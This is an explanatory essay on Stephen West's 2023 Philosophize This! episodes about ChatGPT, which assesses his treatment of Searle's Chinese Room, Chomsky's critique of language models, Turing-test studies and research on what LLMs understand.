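# Stephen West's Philosophize This! episodes on ChatGPT and large language models

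## The podcast, its listeners and its 2023 episodes on AI

*Philosophize This!* is a philosophy podcast for beginners. Stephen West, an American with no academic training in philosophy, has produced it since 2013, according to mymind's *Into the mind of Stephen West* (2023). He reads each episode alone from a script he has written, and episodes usually last a little over half an hour. The show first covered the history of philosophy roughly in order, starting with the Presocratics, the earliest Greek philosophers. In the summer of 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, West devoted five episodes (183 to 187) to AI. He asked whether ChatGPT is intelligent, whether more capable machines could endanger humanity, and what AI and digital surveillance are doing to society.

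Most of the arguments in those episodes come from people other than West. To judge an argument, a listener has to know whose it is and what kind of machine it is about, and the audio doesn't always make either one clear.

### A host from outside the university

West told his life story in *Stephen West*, an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss. Child protection workers took him from his parents when he was nine. At 16 he left school to support himself, first bagging groceries and later moving boxes in a supermarket warehouse near Seattle. He wanted a mentor, so he searched Google for "wisest person in the history of the world" and found Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*. The warehouse was a good place to study because he could listen to audiobooks for ten hours a day.

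West's only formal education in philosophy was a few community college classes, and his accounts of them conflict. In an early autobiographical note, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous quoted in *A True Lover of Philosophy*, he wrote that Philosophy 101 "changed me forever", although he hated the teacher and the textbook. Years later he told Joel Tannenbaum, in *Interview with Stephen West of "Philosophize This!"*, that the class was boring and elitist and did not make him want to read more. Either way, he learned philosophy from books, largely secondary sources in which experts explain a philosopher's work. He told Ferriss that beginners should also start with an explainer, because the originals will make more sense afterward. By that standard, an episode on John Searle or Noam Chomsky prepares listeners to read the philosopher's own work.

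West got the idea for the show during the same warehouse shifts. He listened to the popular philosophy podcasts of the time and thought they required too much prior knowledge. He told Ferriss he wanted to make something "a little more humanizing, a little more translating". Dan Carlin's *Hardcore History*, another one-man show by an enthusiast who wasn't a professor, encouraged him.

The show had 20 episodes when Daily Nous wrote about it and 225 by the time of the Ferriss interview. The podcast index canoncannon lists a new solo episode from April 2026 in its entry *Philosophize This!*. West told Tannenbaum that people in advertising complain he has no "transactable market", because his audience varies so widely in age and interests.

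Most people who have written about the show love it. The Daily Nous post drew comments for years, several of them comparing West to Eric Hoffer, the American dockworker who became a well-known writer on philosophy and society. Readers who return to an old post to praise a podcast are fans, so their comments are better evidence that West can hold a beginner's attention than that he gets things right. One better-qualified commenter, Henry Kass, who said he had taught political philosophy for over 50 years, wrote in 2019 that West's was the most lucid introduction to Heidegger he had come across. James (2022), a student reviewer at University College, Oxford, credited West in *Philosophize This!* with considering opposing arguments as he goes, and said the episodes on Albert Camus had led him to read Camus's own books.

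All of that is about the show in general. James wrote sixteen months before the first AI episode, and none of the commenters discusses what West said about ChatGPT, so their praise doesn't show how well he handled the subject.

### Speaking as someone else

West has described his method several times in fairly consistent terms. He told Tannenbaum that he treats a thinker as a collection of assumptions and a set of questions that seemed worth answering at the time. He looks for an assumption about what exists and follows it through the thinker's views on knowledge, then ethics, then politics, so that, if it works, the episode feels like a story.

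When West delivers the script, he takes the thinker's side while presenting their ideas. "I'm almost method acting a thinker," he told Ferriss, adding that he tries to "entertain ideas without accepting them". He told the philosophers Peter Singer and Kasia de Lazari-Radek, in Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer's *New Podcast Release*, that he sees reading philosophy as "self-emptying", an effort to remove his own bias and take on another way of seeing. In the Apple Podcasts notes to a later episode of *Philosophize This!*, he used the phrase "metamodernist steelmanning". To steelman a position is to state it in its strongest form, usually before answering it.

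In *Episode #183* of Philosophize This!, West voices different sides of an argument about AI in turn. He first presents Searle's case at length, then has an imagined defender of ChatGPT object that the technology has moved on since the 1980s, and then has Chomsky answer the defender. Only short phrases such as "John Searle might say back" or "this kind of person may say" mark the changes of speaker, so a listener who misses one may mistake a character's view for West's own. In *Episode #184*, West goes further and stages an explicit dialogue between two composite characters, a skeptic and a person worried about AI risk.

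West rarely speaks for himself rather than for the thinkers he presents. He does so in episode 183, saying "this is ME talking not Noam Chomsky" before arguing that merely believing human-level AI is close already does harm. In episode 184 he describes a point as "just my opinion", but the opinion is about how the writer Sam Harris would reply to a critic, so it reveals little about West's own view of AI. In episode 187, on freedom and security, he declines to apply the debate to current disputes, saying "it's not my JOB to be political".

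I would be a mistake to conclude that everything without such a flag is ventriloquism.

Near the end of episode 184, West states flatly, in his own voice, that technology is not neutral. He also gives the last word to Chomsky in episode 183 and to the worried party in episode 184, where the skeptic's objections mostly set up the replies. Speaking through characters gives each thinker a generous hearing, but it leaves nobody to correct the factual claims those characters make.

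### The five episodes

West's website lists the episodes with short summaries on a page named after a later episode, *Should we overthrow the government tomorrow?*. The exact release date of episode 184 comes from the podcast app Metacast, whose page *Is Artificial Intelligence really an existential risk?* (2023) uses "risk" where West's site has "threat". Episodes 185 to 187 followed later that year, since West still refers to 2023 as the present in episode 187.

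| No. | Title | Released | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 | Is ChatGPT really intelligent? | July 2023 | Does ChatGPT understand anything, or does it only imitate intelligence? |
| 184 | Is Artificial Intelligence really an existential threat? | 2 August 2023 | Could a machine far more intelligent than people endanger them without malice? |
| 185 | Should we prepare for an AI revolution? | Later in 2023 | What will AI that generates text and images do to work, media and democracy? |
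| 186 | Are we heading for a digital prison? | Later in 2023 | Do algorithms that monitor people also narrow their choices? |
| 187 | How much freedom would you trade for security? | Later in 2023 | What does a person lose by giving up privacy? |

The AI episodes grew out of a series on the philosophy of mind. In episode 179, West turned from the history of philosophy to present-day problems, starting with consciousness and why it is hard to explain how a physical brain gives rise to experience. Episode 180 covered panpsychism, the theory that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter. Episode 181 covered illusionism, which treats our sense of a special inner experience as a misleading picture that the brain produces. West introduced *Episode #182*, on free will, as part of the same series.

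That episode ended with a self-driving car that seems, from outside, to choose its route and parking space, though people programmed it to behave that way. West returns to the car early in episode 183 and raises the same doubt about a chatbot, suggesting that a machine that talks like an intelligent being may only appear to be one. This leads him to Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. He also recalls an earlier episode on Susan Sontag, which dealt with the metaphors people use for illness and the mind, when he discusses Searle's complaint that every generation compares the mind to its latest machine. In episode 184, he borrows the idea of many mental processes running in parallel from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom he had covered under illusionism, and wonders whether general intelligence could arise from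 many limited programs working together.

West told Tannenbaum that he never plans the order of his episodes, though it looks planned. He reads his email, and if about twenty listeners say that an episode reminded them of the same topic, he covers that topic next. The lack of a plan sometimes shows, as when he acknowledges near the end of episode 184 that he had promised to cover the social effects of narrow AI in that episode, and moves them to episode 185.

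### What a large language model does

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In *The Philosopher, the Bot, the Student, His Essay*, the philosopher Allen Stairs (2023) asked ChatGPT how such programs work. It replied that the user supplies a piece of text, called the prompt, and the model continues it.

It generates that continuation one small piece at a time. Take the prompt "She poured the tea into the", and pretend that only three words could come next. The probabilities here are made up:

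| Candidate | Probability *p* | Penalty if this is the real next word, −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| pot | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| sea | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The program picks a word, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities, in which case "cup" comes up about 80 times in 100 and "sea" about five. If it picks "cup", it adds the word to the text and repeats the calculation on "She poured the tea into the cup". A reply of a few hundred words takes at least a few hundred rounds. A real model gives a probability to each of the many thousands of words and word fragments in its vocabulary.

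The last column shows how the model learns its probabilities. During training, a procedure gives the model a passage that a person wrote and compares the model's prediction with the word that follows. The penalty is small if that word is "cup", but large if the passage was about the Boston Tea Party and the word is "sea". The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers from which it computes its probabilities, so that the model would give the real word a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text.

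The training data are the text, and the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. As a much simpler example, someone who fits a straight line, *y* = *ax* + *b*, to a thousand measurements has a thousand data points and two parameters, *a* and *b*. Once the line is fitted, it can still be used to make predictions if the measurements are discarded.

Episode 183 confuses parameters with training data. "ChatGPT is trained on BILLIONS of parameters of information," West says, but OpenAI actually trained a model with billions of parameters on a huge body of text. West is speaking as an imagined defender of ChatGPT, though he doesn't correct the line and shows no sign of having made the error on purpose. The error has little effect on the rest of the episode, but it makes the model sound like an archive that looks things up, which is misleading in an argument about understanding. The defender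 also says that these programs "learn from their mistakes". They do so in training, but an ordinary conversation doesn't change their parameters.

A larger gap in the episode is that West describes only prediction from patterns in the data and leaves out the second stage of ChatGPT's training. The history blog ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) covers both stages. It puts the text base at a reported 570 gigabytes, with nothing later than 2021. In the second stage, human trainers wrote suitable answers to sample prompts for the model to learn from. They also ranked several of the model's own answers from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to push the model toward the kind of answer people preferred. As a result, ChatGPT's most likely next word is no longer simply the one its original text would suggest. Any argument that ChatGPT can only repeat what was most common in its training text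 has to account for the effect of these human judgments.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

West uses two sets of terms for how capable an AI is. In episode 183, he distinguishes "weak AI", such as a calculator, which simulates a single aspect of human intelligence, from "strong AI", which understands, learns and adapts at a human level or above. In episode 184, he switches to a more useful three-part division. Narrow AI does well at one task or a limited range of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can learn and act across the open-ended range of tasks that humans manage. Superintelligence is far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.

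Breadth and level of ability are separate measures. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman but narrow, because it can do nothing else. AGI requires broad ability at roughly a human level, and superintelligence requires the same breadth at a level far beyond that of humans.

West classifies ChatGPT as narrow AI, along with chess programs and image recognition, which was an awkward fit even in 2023. Chess is a closed system with fixed rules, whereas people were asking ChatGPT for shopping lists and explanations of gravity. In episode 184, West imagines a defender of ChatGPT who points out that it does "TONS of stuff it wasn't even optimized to DO". It seems better to say that breadth comes in degrees, and that ChatGPT already had much more of it than a chess program. The definitions don't specify how many tasks a system must handle to count as general, which is one reason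 people looking at the same system can disagree about how close AGI is.

The change of terms also drops the requirement of understanding, which West includes in his definition of "strong AI" in episode 183. In 184 he says that a general intelligence would need only the ability to cope with the open world, not consciousness or a mind. Someone could therefore agree with Searle that no computer understands a word it produces and still expect computers to match people at every task.

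## Searle's Chinese Room and whether ChatGPT understands

In episode 183 of Philosophize This!, West traces the question of whether ChatGPT understands back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who asked how anyone could know whether a machine was intelligent. In 1950, Turing answered with a game now called the Turing test. A judge holds two text conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and has to say which is the person. If judges can't reliably tell, the machine passes. Speaking for Turing, West asks "what are we even splitting hairs over" once a machine can fool an intelligent judge.

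John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, denied that behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. He held that computer programs work only with syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, and not with semantics, what the symbols mean. West first illustrates this with a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic, though nobody thinks it knows what arithmetic is. A faster calculator wouldn't know either. West then uses the Chinese Room to answer the objection that ChatGPT is obviously different because it can explain gravity and write a shopping list.

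### The room and the argument

Searle asks you to imagine sitting alone in a room, knowing no Chinese. People push slips of paper under the door with questions written in Chinese, and you use a giant book, written in English, to look up which symbols to send back. With a good enough book and enough time, your replies would look like a native speaker's, but you still wouldn't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise pass Turing's test by following rules without understanding anything.

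West dates the Chinese Room to the mid-1980s, but Searle introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). West may have been thinking of Searle's 1984 book, *Minds, Brains and Science*, which repeats the argument. Searle's original target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some AI researchers took this to mean that the program literally understood the story.

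In Searle's version, the person in the room also answers questions in English, a detail West leaves out. To someone outside, the English and Chinese answers are equally good. Searle doesn't have to define understanding, because the person can tell that they understand the English and not the Chinese.

The argument, put as premises and a conclusion, is short:

1. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone or anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
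2. A person who knows no Chinese could run the program by hand and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the right program isn't enough to understand Chinese.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says brains are machines that think. He denies only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs a program, since the symbols in a program have "only a syntax but no semantics". Searle uses "strong AI" for the view he is attacking, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, whereas West uses it for a level of ability.

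West also says of the Chinese Room that "They've actually RUN this experiment in the real world" and that it works. He gives no source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions one empirical test, by Christian Kaernbach in 2005, but it tested a reply to Searle. It's hard to see how anyone could have run the full experiment by hand. A language model with a billion parameters needs roughly a billion multiplications for each fragment of a word, so a person doing one per second would need more than thirty years to produce the first fragment. Searle's argument doesn't require anyone to have run the experiment, because he assumes that the room fools people, and the dispute is over what follows from that.

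### Rules that nobody wrote

West's imagined defender of ChatGPT objects that it learns from data, unlike the programs of 1985. Since Chomsky gives the reply, listeners don't hear what Searle would say. A toy example helps here. Suppose the rulebook has two lines:

- If the slip reads 雪是白的吗？, send back 是.
- If the slip reads 煤是白的吗？, send back 不是.

The person inside the room doesn't know that the questions are whether snow is white and whether coal is white, or that the answers are "yes" and "no".

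Now replace the book with a model that has a single adjustable number, the weight *w*. Code the snow slip as *x* = 1 and the coal slip as *x* = −1. The model sends back "yes" with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*wx*))

and "no" otherwise. It starts at *w* = 0, which makes it a coin toss. After each slip, a training procedure adds *x*(*t* − *p*) to the weight, where *t* is 1 if the right answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no".

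| Slip | Right answer | Probability of "yes" before correction | Weight after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coal | no | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Snow | yes | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Coal | no | 0.24 | 1.41 |

After four corrections, the model answers each slip correctly about 80 times in 100, and more training brings that number closer to 100, though nobody wrote a rule about snow or coal.

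But the person in the room could run this too. They could multiply by *w*, work out the probability and draw a random number. Given the right answers, they could even carry out the training and still not know that 雪 means snow. Searle anticipated this, writing that "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer", a human could follow them without understanding anything. I think he is right that learning, as such, doesn't exempt a computer from his argument.

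Searle also claims that any meaning a computer seems to have comes entirely from its programmers and users. Language models weaken this claim, because no programmer had in mind the rules that billions of learned weights encode, and researchers have to run experiments to find out what those rules are. Searle's image of a rulebook also becomes less reliable. A two-line rulebook plainly contains nothing but pairs of shapes, but nobody can tell what a rulebook with billions of learned entries contains just by imagining it.

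### Beer cans, pizza and the brain

Searle is arguing more broadly against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the job it does, whatever it's made of. On that theory, pain could occur in neurons or silicon if it had the right causes and effects. In West's account, Searle imagines a computer built from old beer cans, windmills and ropes, with sensors for light and vibration, and asks whether a mind would appear if the computer had all the right inputs and outputs. He thinks the answer is clearly no.

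Searle's 1980 paper has a better example than the beer cans, which don't appear in it. He imagines a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man runs the program by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse. Chinese answers come out at the far end, and Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. A functionalist can disagree and say that the pipes would amount to a very strange, very slow mind. That sounds absurd, but the idea that three pounds of tissue can enjoy a joke might sound absurd too if we didn't already know it was true.

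West also asks why a computer model of a mind should have a mind, when a computer model of digestion will never digest a pizza. Searle makes the same point in his paper with a simulated fire that burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm that leaves everyone dry. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that imitates a person adding numbers gets a real sum. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or more like addition, and the pizza example doesn't settle that.

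West does challenge Searle here, asking why only biological matter could do the kind of processing that produces a mind. He suggests that this assumption "seems a little anthropocentric". He replies on Searle's behalf that minds needn't be human or even biological, but that we have no basis for equating what computers do with what brains do. This is fair to the paper, in which Searle allows that Martians might have minds with brains made of different stuff. Searle compares the question of whether other materials could produce a mind to whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. In his view, a mind needs the brain's "causal powers", its physical capacity to produce mental states.

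West blurs this a little when he adds that Searle suspects minds *require* our biology. Searle has an answer to the charge of anthropocentrism. The real weakness in his position is that he doesn't say in the paper which causal powers matter, so nobody can check whether a silicon chip has them.

West reports Searle's complaint that each generation compares the mind to its latest technology, with Leibniz's mill among the examples. But Leibniz used the mill to argue against a mechanical account of the mind. He imagined walking around inside a thinking machine, as if inside a mill, and finding only parts pushing on each other, with nothing to explain perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his mill as an ancestor of the Chinese Room.

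### The systems reply and the man who memorized the book

In episode 184 of Philosophize This!, West presents a reply from Searle's critics. They argue that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the book and the scratch paper, does. West compares the system to a brain, which understands English even though no single neuron does.

Searle had already replied to this in 1980, but West leaves the reply out. Searle imagined the man memorizing the entire book, doing all the calculations in his head and leaving the room. The man is then the whole system, but he still doesn't understand Chinese, and the system has no other part that could. Searle also found it hard to take seriously the idea that a man and some bits of paper might together understand Chinese when the man alone did not.

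The omission matters because West splits the debate over two episodes, and a listener may hear only one. Episode 183 presents Searle's argument without his critics' replies, while episode 184 presents the best-known reply without mentioning that Searle answered it.

His answer isn't decisive, either. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, responded in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man who had memorized the rules Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy agreed that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but claimed that Jekyll might if he met the other conditions for understanding. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he compared the man to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions.

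The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a useful test from the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks the man in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, the reply won't give the man's own height or breakfast, because it comes from the program. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't the man, and asking him can't settle whether anyone does.

I think the critics are right to reject Searle's argument that the Chinese system doesn't understand because the man doesn't and the system is part of him. As the philosopher Jack Copeland points out, something in our brains solves the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even in people who can't do the mathematics. But this shows only that a system *could* understand, not that it does. West's comparison with neurons has the same limit, because we know that brains understand but don't know whether the room does.

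### Machines have passed the test

Searle had to imagine a program that passed Turing's test, but Jones and Bergen (2026) tested real ones in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people online. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some models had instructions to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, then ran 396 more with a fifteen-minute limit and a newer model, GPT-5.

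| AI witness | Told to play the character? | Judged to be the human, 5 minutes | Judged to be the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | Not applicable | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |

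A score of 50% means that judges were guessing. When GPT-4.5 had the character instructions, judges picked it over the real person almost three times in four.

Turing might have called that intelligence, but the details support Searle, at least on whether the test is a good one. The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights, and a description of a slangy teenager probably didn't double how much the model understood. ELIZA, which follows simple hand-written rules much like the book in the room, scored about as well as GPT-4o did without the character. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

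### Looking inside the rulebook

If conversation can't settle whether a model understands, researchers can look at what it does internally. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue from such work that LLMs have some forms of understanding. Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the board or the rules. In Othello, one move can flip many discs to the other color, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model still produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training data.

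The researchers then found a record of the board in the model's internal activity. They trained a second, smaller program to read the state of each square from that activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they altered the record so that a black disc became white, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, which showed that it was using the record to play. Near the end of games, however, it seemed to rely less on the record and more on shortcuts.

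This is good evidence against the idea that language models only match surface patterns of words, but it doesn't count against Searle, whose argument never depended on that idea. A person could do all of Othello-GPT's calculations by hand, including the ones that track the board, without knowing that they were playing a game. West misses the difference between Searle's argument and the claim about surface patterns when he later calls Chomsky's complaint about statistical prediction "the chinese room all OVER again".

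Skeptics also raise the symbol-grounding problem, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each word leads only to more words, and at some point one of them has to connect to something outside language. Othello is a favorable example for the other side because the moves determine the position of every disc, whereas no amount of text determines the taste of a hamburger in that way.

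Some models now take in images as well as text. Beckmann and Queloz describe an internal feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers turned the feature up to ten times its normal maximum, the model's responses identified it as the bridge. A link between words and pictures partly meets Harnad's demand. It wouldn't persuade Searle, who had considered a robot with a television camera and replied that the man inside would just receive more symbols.

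The evidence on performance is mixed too. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review studies in which LLMs solve tasks that researchers once thought needed humanlike cognition, as well as failures that show how differently LLMs work from humans. Beckmann and Queloz expect this mixture because they find memorized fragments and crude shortcuts alongside more sophisticated mechanisms in the same model.

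Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Beckmann and Queloz take it to be a grasp of how things connect, which comes in degrees and can be detected by experiments. By that standard, Othello-GPT understands something about Othello. Searle also accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood German less well than French, but he held that computers understand nothing. In later work he tied understanding closely to consciousness. If he's right about that, no discovery about a model's inner workings could show that it understands, because a person could always do the same calculations and still not understand.

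## Chomsky's case against ChatGPT's intelligence, and West's own view

Searle's argument covers every possible program, so no new program can count against it. In the second half of episode 183, West turns to the American linguist Noam Chomsky, who argues about the programs that companies have built. Chomsky thinks ChatGPT works in the wrong way to be intelligent, and he makes claims about what such programs can't do, which researchers can check.

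West's main source is *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 New York Times opinion article by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull. He quotes it at length but mixes in remarks that Chomsky made elsewhere. The article doesn't contrast engineering with science or mention the periodic table, nuclear war or climate change. The phrase "high-tech plagiarism" comes from an interview about education, according to My Modern Met's *Noam Chomsky Says ChatGPT Is a Form of "High-Tech Plagiarism"*. Chomsky was complaining about what chatbots do to students' learning, whereas West uses the phrase to describe how the technology works.

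### The falling apple

West begins with the difference between engineering and science. A bridge is useful engineering, but people may learn nothing new about the world from it. Chomsky puts language models in the same category. They may be good for transcription and translation, but the purpose of science is to explain.

The article illustrates the difference with an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation also includes the cause and what would have happened without it, for example that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. Chomsky and colleagues argue that machine learning stops at prediction and "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

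West extends this with his own thought experiment, in which a language model is trained on the texts of Aristotle's time, when the accepted answer was that apples fall because the earth is their natural place. He says such a model would never come up with Einstein's answer, that mass curves space-time. He is probably right, but nobody in Aristotle's time came up with it either. People needed more than two thousand years, during which they invented telescopes, accurate clocks and a new geometry. A fairer test would give a model everything physicists knew in 1910.

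The argument also confuses two senses of "probable". The article quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that scientists look for "powerful and highly improbable theories". Popper meant that a theory with more content can be wrong in more ways. "The apple will fall" is more probable than "the apple will fall 4.9 meters in the first second", because the first is true whenever the second is. A language model's probabilities are about the next word, so a program that picks likely words isn't restricted to likely theories. In a physics textbook, "space-time" is a very likely word after "mass curves", however bold the theory was in 1915. Almost any long sentence is also improbable as a whole. If each of 20 words had a probability of 0.5, the chance of that exact sentence would be 0.5²⁰, about one in a million.

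### Undergeneration, overgeneration and Mars

West calls the ancient chatbot's failure a classic example of what Chomsky means by "undergeneration". In the article, "undergeneration" and "overgeneration" mean something else, and linguists use them in a third sense when they describe grammars.

| | West | Chomsky and colleagues | Linguists, of a grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergeneration | Leaving out good answers because they were rare in the training data | Refusing to commit to any decision, with indifference to the consequences | Failing to produce sentences that speakers accept |
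| Overgeneration | Giving answers that are grammatical but make no sense | Producing truths and falsehoods, and endorsing ethical and unethical decisions, alike | Producing sentences that speakers reject |

West uses "undergeneration" much as the linguists do. But he reduces the moral half of the article's complaint to a remark that an AGI would have to know what ought never to be the case.

The article supports its moral criticism with a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and said that, as an AI, it had no personal perspective. Chomsky and colleagues compare this to "the banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase for the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. But they also write that ChatGPT's programmers had deliberately kept it out of controversial discussions to avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft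 chatbot that posted racist and misogynistic messages in 2016. If that is why ChatGPT wouldn't take a side, the conversation is evidence of what OpenAI allowed, but little evidence of what the model could do.

West's example of overgeneration is the periodic table. He reports Chomsky as saying that a language model asked for the table will list the real elements along with impossible ones, such as unobtanium from science fiction. This clashes with West's own account of undergeneration, in which a program gives the most common answer. The standard table of 118 elements appears in many textbooks, so such a program should get it right. The example works better as an analogy, because a theory that allowed every conceivable language would be as uninformative as a periodic table that listed every conceivable element. That complaint is central to Chomsky's case, but West never mentions the comparison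 with languages.

### Languages no child could learn

Chomsky has long argued that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints on possible human languages that lets them learn a language quickly from little speech. An "impossible" language breaks those constraints, for example with a rule that depends on counting words. Chomsky and colleagues claim that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They link to a single experiment, which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers ran in 2020 on recurrent networks, an older design than ChatGPT's.

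Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim more widely with GPT-2, a small forerunner of ChatGPT's model. They altered a collection of English text in various ways and trained five copies of GPT-2 from scratch on each version. The examples here use whole words, though the researchers shuffled word fragments.

| Version | Example | How well GPT-2 learned it |
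|---|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy bookshelf | Best |
| New random order for every sentence | messy his bookshelf cleans He very | Worst |
| Fixed shuffle within each group of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy | Fairly close to English |
| Reversed | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | Close to its unreversed control |
| Verb ending moved four words to the right | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | Very close to a control with S right after the verb |

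The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct word. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. English had a lower perplexity than every shuffled version throughout training.

Overall scores for the moved verb ending differed little, so Kallini and colleagues examined it more closely. The models predicted the ending best when it came right after the verb, but they did learn to count four words. All of them developed the same internal method for matching the verb to its subject, though the model with the natural rule did so sooner. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 favors languages in which related words are close together, as people seem to.

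So "equal facility" was wrong for GPT-2, but that doesn't settle whether GPT-2 finds the same things difficult as people do. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the experiment compares a counting rule with a rule that puts the ending next to the verb. Human languages have many long-distance rules, but those rules depend on phrase structure. To turn "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "will", because it belongs to the main clause. No rule of the form "move the *n*th word" works for every sentence. A fair test would compare "He clean the bookshelf with glee S", where the ending comes four words after the verb, with "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", where it comes after the object.

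Bowers and Mitchell defend Chomsky in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). They argue that the hardest versions were hard only because they were random or needlessly complicated, and that GPT-2 learned several others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the GPT-2 study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every impossible version was harder than English. Both descriptions fit the results, since some of the gaps were small. Futrell and Mahowald add that in a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

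Later tests haven't settled the question. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, cite two further studies that agree with theirs and one with mixed results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and a recurrent network performed differently, so the 2020 experiment may be weak evidence about ChatGPT. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested eight newer models on sentences such as "John was craving a glass of water cold". The models consistently gave even lower probabilities to grammatical nonsense, such as a glass of "cold laptops". A low probability therefore doesn't show that a model has detected a grammatical error, although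 the model might represent grammar in some other way.

None of this is strong evidence about whether ChatGPT is intelligent. A learner that can master languages no child could is a poor model of a child, but being able to learn more isn't obviously a defect of intelligence. Chomsky's better point is that children learn from far less text than language models do. Bowers and Mitchell put the difference at many orders of magnitude.

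### New discoveries

The idea that language models can't discover anything now looks weakest. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

Far more followed on October 6, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to find an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the AI's proof "invents a completely new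 bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness", which suggests that it wasn't just the most common answer in the training data.

The model also did more than stumble on counterexamples. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 among the 372 results. It adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on most of them.

A result about the fastest way to multiply two large square tables of numbers bears directly on West's claim that a model would never arrive at an improbable theory. With the schoolbook method, doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by eight. Many experts were confident that the best possible method would multiply it by little more than four. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that in November OpenAI's AI proved the true figure is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. Half of that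 result is a proof that no method can do better. Chomsky and colleagues had said that the deepest flaw of these programs was their inability to say what "could not be the case", which is what a proof of impossibility establishes.

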